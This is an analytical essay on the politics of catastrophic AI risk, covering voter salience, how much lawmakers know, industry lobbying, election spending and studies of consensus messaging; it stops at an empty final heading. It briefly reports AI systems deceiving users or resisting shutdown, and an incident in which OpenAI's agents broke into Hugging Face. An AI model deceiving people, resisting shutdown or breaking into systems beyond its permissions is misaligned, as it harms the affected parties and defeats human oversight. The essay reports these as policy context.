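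The share of Americans who named AI as a likely cause of extinction more than doubled between April 2024 and August 2026, but the share who told Gallup that technology was the country's most important problem stayed at 1% or less. Gallup's question would miss a growing group of voters who rank AI third or fourth, though, and such a group could matter in a close election.

Awareness may also affect which rules people want. The Observatory wrote in December 2025 that majority support for regulation aimed specifically at extinction, rather than job losses, was "still unlikely". In the AP-NORC poll, about as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. A government could satisfy many of those who want workers protected with retraining and limits on layoffs, without restricting the development of superintelligence. Voters who understood the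 catastrophic risk might be harder to satisfy with those measures.

Congressional staff seem to have understood that AI was a low priority for voters. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey of senior staff, only 6% expected AI or data centres to be among the three issues that mattered most to midterm voters, while 93% expected inflation and the cost of living to be. Two months later, 4% of voters told Echelon Insights that AI was one of the country's two biggest issues. A member of Congress who ignored AI that spring took little electoral risk, even though most constituents would have supported new rules.

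## What do lawmakers know of expert opinion, and who tells them?

Low salience gives politicians little reason to act on AI, but some may also fail to act because nobody has told them what experts think. The most detailed account of what they know comes from ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence. By mid-May 2025 its staff had briefed more than 70 UK parliamentarians: MPs, members of the House of Lords, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI judged that 80 to 85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks such as drafting a speech.

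The group had given 140 introductory briefings by February 2026, according to García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. García Martínez, who leads the group's work with UK parliamentarians, writes that they were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer has programmed it to. People who don't know this may assume engineers could simply remove the behaviour, which makes a loss of control sound far-fetched.

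These are the impressions of an advocacy group with an interest in showing that lawmakers need briefings. ControlAI didn't test anyone's knowledge or define "somewhat familiar". The people who agreed to meet it may also have been more interested in AI than their colleagues, or they may have known less, since someone who already understood the subject had less need of an introduction.

### Small offices and bad chatbots

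ControlAI mainly blames a lack of time. García Martínez says parliamentarians often have teams of two to five people, who spend much of their time helping constituents. Some members of the House of Lords have no staff at all. Nobody in such an office can spend days reading technical papers about AI and also keep up with all the bills before Parliament.

AI also competes for lawmakers' attention with problems that are easier to act on. If constituents complain about a bus service, their MP can write to the operator. Lawmakers who know about the risk from AI may still not know what to do about it. One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing on superintelligence to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?"

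Bad experiences with chatbots made the warnings less believable. One staffer said ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and not very good at those. This obstacle may be shrinking. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reports a survey of 2,060 American federal policymakers and senior staff in which 27% said AI informed their view of a topic, up from 17% a year earlier. AI was about as common a source as experts and web searches, so some lawmakers may now learn what experts think about AI by asking a chatbot.

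American congressional offices had similar gaps in knowledge. García Martínez quotes an advocate, writing as Mass_Driver, who met people from at least five of these offices in December 2024 who were very surprised to hear that whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. Some of the offices belonged to members of the Judiciary Committee. A few months later, the director of a member's district office asked for material explaining what a data centre is. Mass_Driver was arguing for more spending on advocacy and probably picked striking cases.

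### What lawmakers said in reply

One parliamentarian told ControlAI that if a company were building something unacceptably dangerous, its board would stop it, because that is what boards are for. A board has reason to stop a project that could ruin the company. But a catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the company, and a board that stopped alone might only let a competitor take the lead. Boards can also lack the power to act. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, pressure from staff and investors brought him back within days, although that dispute was not about stopping a particular model.

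Others suspected that chief executives exaggerate the power of AI to attract investment. ControlAI answers that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some employees risked losing millions of dollars in shares by speaking out. This is good evidence that those people are sincere, though they could still be wrong. Lawmakers also have reason to be suspicious. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that companies spent 2023 calling themselves "pro-regulation" and later showed that the promise meant little.

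A more defeatist objection was that governments haven't managed to keep videos of suicides off the internet, so they have no hope of controlling something as powerful as AI. ControlAI replies that this is a reason to act before the technology is released. The comparison is also imperfect, because billions of people can post a video, while only a few companies have enough computing power to train a frontier model. But the objection would apply fully to a model whose weights anyone could download.

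Better information could easily correct the belief that engineers program everything an AI system does. It would be less likely to change the mind of someone who trusts company boards or doubts that governments can enforce a limit, since well-informed people disagree about both.

### Independent surveys

Surveys by other organisations also suggest that many politicians felt uninformed, but most of these surveys are old. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports YouGov's survey of 108 British MPs in May 2023. Only 23% felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society, while 44% were optimistic about it. Carter's *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI* reports that just 6% thought existing regulators had the skills to govern AI. Many of the MPs surveyed lost their seats or retired at the 2024 election.

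In the same spring, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 504 elected officials in American counties, cities and townships (*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, 2025). Thirty percent felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI and 52% did not. Yet 74% thought the government should regulate AI, up from 56% in a similar survey a year earlier. Among Republicans, support rose from 43% to 68%. These officials have no part in treaties, though, and about a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect international conflict.

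State legislators gave similar answers before ChatGPT existed. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 of them in late 2021 and early 2022 for *How New Issues Become Polarized*. Sixty-five percent thought it was better to start regulating AI than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Only about 2% of the legislators invited took part, so those who replied were probably more interested in AI than most.

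None of these surveys seems to have asked lawmakers what they think AI researchers believe, so the perception gap among lawmakers remains unmeasured. Pollsters could start with a single question, asking lawmakers what share of AI researchers put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the share was between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording. A lawmaker who guessed 5% would be badly misinformed about expert opinion, whether or not the experts were right.

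### Congress hears the warnings

Some members of Congress clearly know the warnings. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a June 2025 hearing on AI held by the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, said that no AI, American or Chinese, should be released until it was known to be safe. Jill Tokuda asked whether any government, including her own, could lose control of a system that the whole world would then have to face. Seth Moulton suggested an agreement like the Geneva Conventions. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, thought the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues.

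The committee studies a technological rival, so its members may be better prepared than most lawmakers. Transformer also noted that Congress was then considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

Members of a House Oversight subcommittee raised a wider mix of concerns at a roundtable in April 2026. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reports that they asked about pornographic images of real people, federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, and AI's energy use. Eric Burlison, a Republican, compared an AI-run factory to *Star Trek* and asked how districts could attract AI companies. Eli Crane, another Republican, asked whether anyone there felt that the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, feared disaster within ten years and said, "I don't have faith in this institution" to put guardrails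 in place. More briefings might not change what he was complaining about, which was that Congress wouldn't act.

By September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, more members of Congress were discussing loss of control. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" and sent the company 16 questions. Senator Bernie Sanders invited colleagues to a closed briefing with Hinton and two others who have studied the dangers. In London, the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to the AI minister about the same incident (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

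Politicians can misjudge public opinion as well as expert opinion. Representative Bill Foster, who wants a House select committee on AI, said that AI was consistently among the top issues, "if not the top issue", for voters he met back home. Gallup's national figure was 1% or less. People who seek out a congressman known for his interest in AI are not typical voters, so a member who relies on such conversations may greatly overestimate how much the public cares about an issue.

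### Officials who know and go ahead

In January 2026 the Pentagon published an AI strategy that said "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Its drafters had evidently heard of the alignment problem but thought delay was worse. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a report on what American security specialists believe, quotes the strategy.

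The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 people between April and July 2026, of whom 87% had worked for the US government and 17% had worked in or for Congress. The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and 87% put the chance at 10% or more. Among those who gave both an estimate of the risk of catastrophe and the highest risk they would accept, 61% put the risk at or above that limit.

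The sample is not typical of officials, since 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, supported the project. Still, the survey shows that the American government has employed many people who take the risk seriously. The foreword, by the institute's chief executive and a retired Air Force general, concludes that specialists are mostly right about the risk but that this has not been enough to make their institutions act.

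Some people close to the White House also expect very powerful AI. Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI policy in 2025, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that the chance of superintelligence within 20 years was above 80%. Someone who believes that could favour either a treaty or a race, so his forecast does not show which policy he prefers. But it makes it hard to argue that the administration took its position because nobody there had heard of superintelligence.

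British ministers have been open about the danger too. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic". In January 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in a written answer that the government was optimistic about AI but that advanced systems "could lead to serious security risks". By then the government still hadn't passed the binding rules it had promised.

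Other people hear the warnings and reject them. At the April roundtable, Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told members, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but he still wanted the government to fund AI safety research seriously. A lawmaker who followed his advice would fund the research but see no need for a binding limit.

### Who meets ministers

British ministers publish lists of the organisations they meet. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author used these lists to count meetings about AI between October 2024 and December 2025. They found at least 530 across all departments. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which led on AI policy, held 314 of them, about five a week.

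At that department, they counted 8.7 industry voices for every one from outside industry. Google and its laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while all non-industry organisations had 28 in total. ControlAI had about one meeting with a minister in any department. If each voice means one meeting, the ratio implies about 244 meetings with industry. The remaining 40 or so of the 314 meetings may have included both sides or neither.

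The count leaves out special advisers, informal conversations and ordinary MPs, who don't have to disclose their meetings. It also doesn't show what anyone said, so a minister's meeting with a company might have been about planning permission for a data centre. Ministers have good reasons to meet the companies they may regulate, and without figures for other industries, nobody can tell whether 8.7 to 1 is unusual.

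The authors acknowledge a conflict of interest. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found, and ControlAI commented on a draft. The underlying lists are public, though, so critics can check the count.

Ministers may learn of the danger from meetings with industry. Transformer reports that Kyle met Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis in the first half of 2025 or shortly before. All three had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. They may have told Kyle about the risk, but they would have been less likely to make the case for limits that would cost their companies money.

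Academics also brief politicians, though often about other subjects. In July 2026 Oxford researchers told MPs that Britain could not rely on access to the most advanced foreign AI (Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026)). An MP could take that as a reason to build British models faster.

Jacobson and colleagues found that when American legislators ranked seven groups to listen to about AI, Republicans placed private companies much higher than Democrats did. Both parties ranked academics second on average for AI's social and ethical effects. Two Colorado bills suggest why it could matter whom legislators hear from. In 2021 no academics testified on a bill about AI in insurance pricing, and it passed on a party-line vote. A year later six academics testified in support of a bill to limit facial recognition, and more Republicans voted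 for it. The bills covered different subjects and faced different opponents, so the witnesses may not have caused the difference.

### Lobbying in Washington and Brussels

Mass_Driver counted 299 federal lobbyists at four companies in 2024: 126 at Amazon, 90 at Alphabet, 65 at Meta and 18 at OpenAI. These lobbyists also worked on taxes, competition law and much else. By May 2026 ControlAI had the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefing Congress. lgonza reports that they had met 18 members and the staff of more than 90 offices in about nine months. A small group can therefore reach many offices, but it can't match the companies in following every bill and returning to each office month after month.

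AI companies' spending on lobbying has risen quickly. According to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*, Meta spent $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia $1.9 million, Anthropic $1.01 million and OpenAI $920,000. Nvidia had spent only $80,000 in the same quarter a year earlier. Anthropic, which supports stricter rules than its rivals, outspent OpenAI, so total spending does not measure opposition to regulation.

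The companies don't always win. In June 2025 several industry groups pressed the Senate for the moratorium on state AI laws, and the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, announced an advertising campaign costing at least $1 million. Several Republican senators and the governor of Arkansas objected, and the moratorium collapsed within a day of an apparent compromise (Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*). Congressional aides don't seem to have adopted the industry's view either. In the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026), 57% wanted a mix of federal and state rules.

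By September 2026 OpenAI was lobbying in the other direction. LaCasse reports that its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wanted mandatory national safety requirements and global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to a campaign fund that supports light regulation, so members of Congress could reasonably be unsure which position was the company's.

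In June 2025 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, called in Brussels for a pause in applying the EU's AI Act. Companies had just received a draft code of practice that reportedly contained "streamlined" measures on risk but still provided for outside evaluation. The industry may therefore have softened the rules without removing them, although the Commission could have simplified them for its own reasons.

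### The election funds

American companies and rich donors can also influence lawmakers through super PACs, funds that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest AI funds in the 2026 midterms were Leading the Future and Public First. Each worked through several affiliated committees.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | light national rules | stricter oversight |
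| Main donors | Greg Brockman, Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, about half |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

The sums raised come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), and the spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Both funds spent far less than Elon Musk, who put more than $445 million into the elections.

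Leading the Future's advertisements often didn't mention AI and instead discussed subjects such as immigration and the economy, a tactic that had worked for the cryptocurrency industry in 2024 (Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026)). So when a candidate the group opposed lost, voters had not necessarily rejected AI regulation.

Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI safety law, who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. It spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost in June even though his side spent more, so money alone can't explain the result, but a legislator elsewhere might still conclude that writing an AI law draws well-funded opposition. Bores said the spending had served to "elevate the issue of AI". Leading the Future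 also lost support because of it. Brockman dropped plans for a second $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested, and the fund's only named Democratic donor, Ron Conway, said he wouldn't give again.

Leading the Future was more cautious in the autumn. By late October, only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. Many of the fund's candidates were in safe seats, which helps explain why it won so often. Its largest general-election expenditure, more than $4 million, supported a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Republicans usually win easily (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

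White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that AI and cryptocurrency funds backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the vote. Cryptocurrency's main fund alone spent $166 million, so her count is weak evidence about AI money.

Supporters of regulation had some clear successes. Public First helped several winning candidates, including Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major AI laws in California and Colorado. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, spent more than $1 million against two candidates, both of whom lost (UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). But Public First had much less success with Republicans, and a bill in a divided Senate needs votes from both parties.

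The funds mainly disagreed over whether Congress should override state AI laws, so any candidate's win or loss is weak evidence about support for a treaty on superintelligence.

### Do lawmakers lack information, or reasons to act?

Some lawmakers change their position when they learn about the risk, as we would expect if ignorance were the main obstacle. About half of the UK parliamentarians who met ControlAI without already supporting it later signed its statement. But those who agreed to a meeting may have been more open to persuasion than their colleagues, and signing a statement is easier than voting against one's party.

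Several politicians have not done what their backers want, which suggests that money is not the main obstacle. The fund Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the fund's main beneficiaries in the House races, wants federal guardrails. The fund may have chosen likely winners in the hope that they would listen to it later.

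Neither small staffs nor lobbyists kept state legislatures from acting on AI. In 2025 they considered more than 1,000 AI bills, and 38 states passed about 100 laws between them, according to *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026). Most of the laws dealt with concrete problems such as protecting children and consumers, where legislators could see the harm and had familiar legal tools. They can't see the harm from catastrophic risk, and they have no familiar legal tools for it.

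The two explanations also overlap, because lobbyists supply information. In a 2006 article, the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff described lobbying as a subsidy in which lobbyists give sympathetic legislators research, drafting and advice that their own offices can't afford. This can work without changing anyone's mind, because legislators who already want light rules get more help than those who want strict ones. The help matters most to offices with the fewest staff.

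Ignorance explains the silence of ordinary legislators better than it explains the lack of a treaty. Presidents and ministers negotiate treaties, and for years the American and British governments have included people who understood the warnings. Their refusal to negotiate has more to do with rivalry between countries, hopes for economic growth and doubts about the risk. Legislators matter more when a measure needs their approval, because a minority can be enough to stop it. In the US Senate, ending debate on an ordinary bill takes 60 votes, so 41 senators can block it. A treaty needs a two-thirds majority, so 34 can block it if all 100 vote.

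Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 senators would support strict limits on AI today, 35 more would if they understood the risk, and the remaining 35 would refuse because of their donors, their ideology or their distrust of China. If every senator were perfectly briefed, the limits would get 65 votes, enough to pass a domestic law through the Senate but two short of the 67 needed to approve a treaty.

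## Does telling people what experts think change their views?

People who brief politicians or campaign about AI risk mostly assume that learning what experts think makes people more worried, and then more willing to support limits. Psychologists have tested a similar assumption about climate change for more than a decade. In their "gateway belief model", a person's belief about what scientists think influences their other beliefs on the subject.

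### The gateway belief model

Suppose a woman reads that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. She had thought the figure was about two-thirds, so she raises her estimate. She can't check the science herself, but she takes such wide agreement as a sign that the scientists are right. She becomes slightly more convinced that climate change is real and slightly more worried about it, which makes her slightly more willing to support action.

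In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) tested these steps on 1,104 Americans. Everyone answered the same questions at the start and end of an online survey. In between, most groups saw the 97% figure in forms such as plain text or a pie chart, while a control group did not. The message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 percentage points compared with the control group.

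The later steps were much weaker. Each extra point of perceived agreement, on a 100-point scale, was associated with 0.12 more points of belief that climate change is happening, 0.15 more of belief that humans cause it, and 0.07 more of worry. Both beliefs were also associated with slightly more worry. Support for action was 0.19 points higher for each extra point of worry and 0.08 points higher for each extra point of either belief. Multiplying these numbers along each route and adding the results gives about 1.3 more points of worry and half a point more support from the 12.8-point increase in perceived agreement.

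Većkalov, Geiger, van der Linden and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test with 10,527 people in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. They reported effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary.

| Step in the model | American study: average change during the survey, in points out of 100 | 27-country study: effect of the 97% message (d) |
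|---|---|---|
| Perceived scientific agreement | 12.7 | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 3.9 | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 4.0 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 4.5 | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 1.7 | 0.02 |

If we picked one person at random who saw the message and one who didn't, the one who saw it would give the higher estimate of scientific agreement about 63% of the time (d = 0.47). They would be more worried about 51% of the time (d = 0.05), barely more than chance. Većkalov and colleagues found weak evidence that the message had no direct effect on support. They concluded that a single message doesn't seem to be enough to change people's views on major policies.

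### Why critics doubt the model

Van der Linden and colleagues randomized who saw the message, but not whose estimate of scientific agreement went up. People who raised their estimates most may have been more open to persuasion in general, so their worry could have risen too without the higher estimates causing it.

Evidence from Poland supports this criticism. In *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, Czarnek and Kossowska (2024) asked people what share of medical scientists considered COVID-19 vaccines safe. Their answers correlated at 0.69 with belief that the vaccines worked, which is very high for a survey. But in two experiments, telling people about the scientific agreement raised their estimates without significantly changing their attitudes or their intention to get vaccinated. Trust in scientists may explain the original correlation, since it was closely related to both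 answers. The experiments were too small to rule out an effect as weak as those in the 27-country study.

Another suspicion is that people who have just read "97%" only repeat it when asked. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* reanalysed two large datasets, including the one from 27 countries. It found that people who saw the message had more accurate estimates than those who didn't, even assuming that every answer at or near 97% was repetition.

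Some psychologists also feared that conservatives would resent the message and shift their views away from those of the experts. *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022) combined 20 experiments with a total of 19,200 participants and found no evidence that the messages backfire, although some conservatives may feel pressured. In the 27-country study, people on the right raised their estimates slightly more than others, probably because they started lower.

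Dan Kahan, a legal scholar who studies how people respond to science, doubts that the results apply outside the laboratory, according to a post on Cultural Cognition. People in an experiment read a single message, but elsewhere they also hear opposing messages from people they trust. Van der Linden and colleagues accept that their experiment may overstate the effect for this reason. Opponents can also use the same method. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* cites experiments in which people lowered their estimates of agreement after reading material from sceptical organisations or news reports that gave sceptics too much space. Anyone who publicises warnings about AI would face the same problem, because a president has called the warnings a "hoax" and several eminent researchers reject them.

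### Tests of the model on AI

The closest test of the gateway model on AI used messages meant to make people more favourable to the technology. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), published in *Science Communication*, reports two experiments with preregistered hypotheses. Messages about scientific agreement led people to perceive more agreement. This perception was associated with more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope, which were in turn associated with more support for AI research and more willingness to raise awareness of it.

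Worry was not part of this chain, so the experiments don't show that a message about catastrophic risk would increase support for limits. They do suggest that people take cues from scientists on AI as well as on climate. Companies that want lighter rules could use those cues as easily as campaigners who want stricter ones.

### Tests of warnings about extinction

The other AI experiments gave people stories or arguments about extinction, not figures on how many experts agree. In *Paper Summary*, Otto (2023) describes one by Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, who recruited 500 American and Dutch participants through Prolific. Each of ten groups of 50 received one article or video, such as a CNN interview, a newspaper column or a clip of Elon Musk. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.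 Videos had a larger effect than articles.

Georgiadis had no control group. Participants estimated the chance of extinction, watched a video about AI causing extinction, and then estimated the chance again. Some probably guessed what the researcher hoped for.

The study's other measure counted awareness as having risen if participants ranked AI higher among the likely causes of extinction after the article or video, or named it for the first time. By this measure, awareness rose in 40% of participants. But the study counted people who moved AI down the list as unchanged, so it could have found a rise even if nothing had changed on average. For example, if a fifth of participants had moved AI up at random and another fifth had moved it down, awareness would have appeared to rise in 20% of them.

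Hoes and Gilardi (2025) avoided both problems in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which tested a common objection to talking about extinction. A 2023 editorial in the journal Nature, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the editorial was right, stories about extinction should make people less concerned about harms such as bias and misinformation.

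Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read either nothing or five headlines with short introductions about extinction, AI's present harms or its benefits. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms did not fall consistently. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third experiment,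 which was larger. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

This is the best evidence that warnings about extinction can change people's views, and that they reduce concern about other problems only a little, if at all. But participants rated each danger separately, so they could be concerned about all of them without having to prioritize. A parliament with time for only one AI bill has to choose, and the experiments can't show whether talk of extinction would affect that choice.

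### What happened at the Harvard event

An hour-long public event changed people's views about as much as a single article or video had in Georgiadis's study. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the results of a talk at Harvard in March 2026 by Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and answered questions. Soares and Kestin also wrote the paper.

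About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 didn't change them. The 15 who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates most, by 12 points on average. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

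These results are weak evidence of how the public would react, because the audience chose to come. Only one of the 89 had never heard the argument before, and people who go to such a talk are probably easier to persuade than those who stay away. Half the audience is also missing from the results, and people who disliked the talk may have been less likely to fill in the second survey.

The event also had no control group. Soares and Kestin could have asked half of the people who wanted to come to wait for a later date, and given that half the same two surveys. Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the arguments and how much to politeness towards the speaker or to an hour of thinking about the subject. Newcomers' views changed most, which fits the idea that they learned something, but newcomers may also be the most inclined to defer to a speaker.

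### Extinction or jobs?

Campaigners disagree about whether to mention extinction to the public at all. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) advise campaigners to start with jobs, children and relationships. They argue that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced.

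In one survey, 1,063 Americans judged which of 18 messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. There were three messages on each of six themes. Each person saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and did this 15 times. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Extinction ranked last overall but fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

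This method ranks messages but doesn't show how well any of them works. The ranking could look the same whether 40% of people would sign a petition about jobs and 35% would sign one about extinction, or only 4% and 1% would. Each theme also had only three messages, so one odd line about AI as a therapist was enough to lower the ranking of the whole mental health theme. And in focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the issue to politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility.

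In March 2026, Social Change Lab, which researches social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms, according to the essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Over a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The results support the view of Trippenbach and colleagues that extinction motivates people least, but give less support to their advice to start from jobs and relationships.

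People who prefer to state the risk of extinction plainly have several replies. *Big bang, low bar* argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. A campaign that never mentions extinction doesn't give people the main reason for a treaty. Supporters who join to protect jobs may drop out once they get retraining, or may feel deceived if they learn that the organisers were worried about something else all along.

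Trippenbach and colleagues expect pressure over everyday harms to make AI politically important and so create demand for wider rules. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. After the British teenager Molly Russell died, her father's campaign about harmful posts on Instagram helped bring about the Act, which covers far more than the harm that prompted it. But the Act still deals with what people see online. An AI law that grew in the same way might cover chatbots for adults as well as for children without restricting the training of more powerful systems.

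The best message may also depend on the audience. According to the same essay, ControlAI won over more than a hundred parliamentarians by talking about extinction, but campaigners should raise other subjects with the public. Politicians can ask questions for half an hour, while a voter may look at a leaflet for only ten seconds. Using different messages could still cause problems, since voters can read what campaigners tell politicians.

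### A real incident as evidence

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests a way to combine the two messages. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about what they are hearing. Engagious, which tests messages for businesses and advocacy groups, ran the sessions in July and August with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It has not said who commissioned them or how many people took part.

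The July script began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, and then cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as evidence that catastrophe was possible. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By August more was known about how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the effect was sizeable and that people no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering.

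The July result fits poorly with the gateway model, because warnings from people who know the technology well did not persuade conservatives. But the warnings came from three executives, so they did not convey a scientific consensus, and listeners may suspect executives of commercial motives. A message about the views of thousands of researchers might persuade more people.

Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, so it can't attribute all of the improvement to the Hugging Face story. It replaced an argument that AI makes people stupider with one that AI is dehumanising, and the new script admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. Focus groups are also too small to show how common a reaction is. Engagious describes the opposing script as full of weak arguments, and stronger ones might have undone some of the effect.

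Participants in the first round supported six policy measures, including government testing of AI systems, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China free to do as it liked, and most of them supported a binding international agreement for that reason.

### What could campaigners truthfully say?

AI researchers are far from the 97% agreement among climate scientists, so a campaigner who copied the climate message would mislead people. Većkalov and colleagues tested the effect of adding a somewhat weaker agreement to the 97% figure, by also telling people that 88% of surveyed UN climate panel authors considered climate change a crisis. The addition did not increase people's worry or their support for action. One reason may be that people had already guessed the 88% figure to within about four points on average. Another may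 be that 88% still shows that some experts disagree.

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, most AI researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority, and nearly half put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more. A campaigner could truthfully report these findings, but it would be false to say that AI researchers agree that catastrophe is likely or that they all want a treaty.

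Two accurate figures from the same survey of AI researchers can push people's views in opposite directions. In June 2023 the median American put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 15%. Someone who shared that estimate might become less worried on hearing that the typical researcher said 5%, but more worried on hearing that nearly half said 10% or more. A campaigner who quoted only the second figure would be accurate but selective. A fairer message would give both and add that most researchers want more work on safety.

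The effect of such a message would depend on what people already thought researchers believed, and nobody seems to have measured this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people think 30% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more, and then learn that it is 47%. In van der Linden and colleagues' climate study, participants' estimates started 30 points below the true figure and moved about 43% of the way towards it. If people did the same for AI, their estimate would rise by about 7 points and, using the climate study's other numbers, their support for action would rise by about 0.3 points on a 100-point scale. If they had first guessed 60%, the message would lower their estimate instead.

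Telling people what AI researchers think might also change how people see the researchers. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024) proposes that people learn something about climate scientists, as well as the climate, from a consensus message. AI researchers who said their own field might destroy humanity could seem unusually honest, but people might also wonder why they kept working in it.

### What nobody has tested

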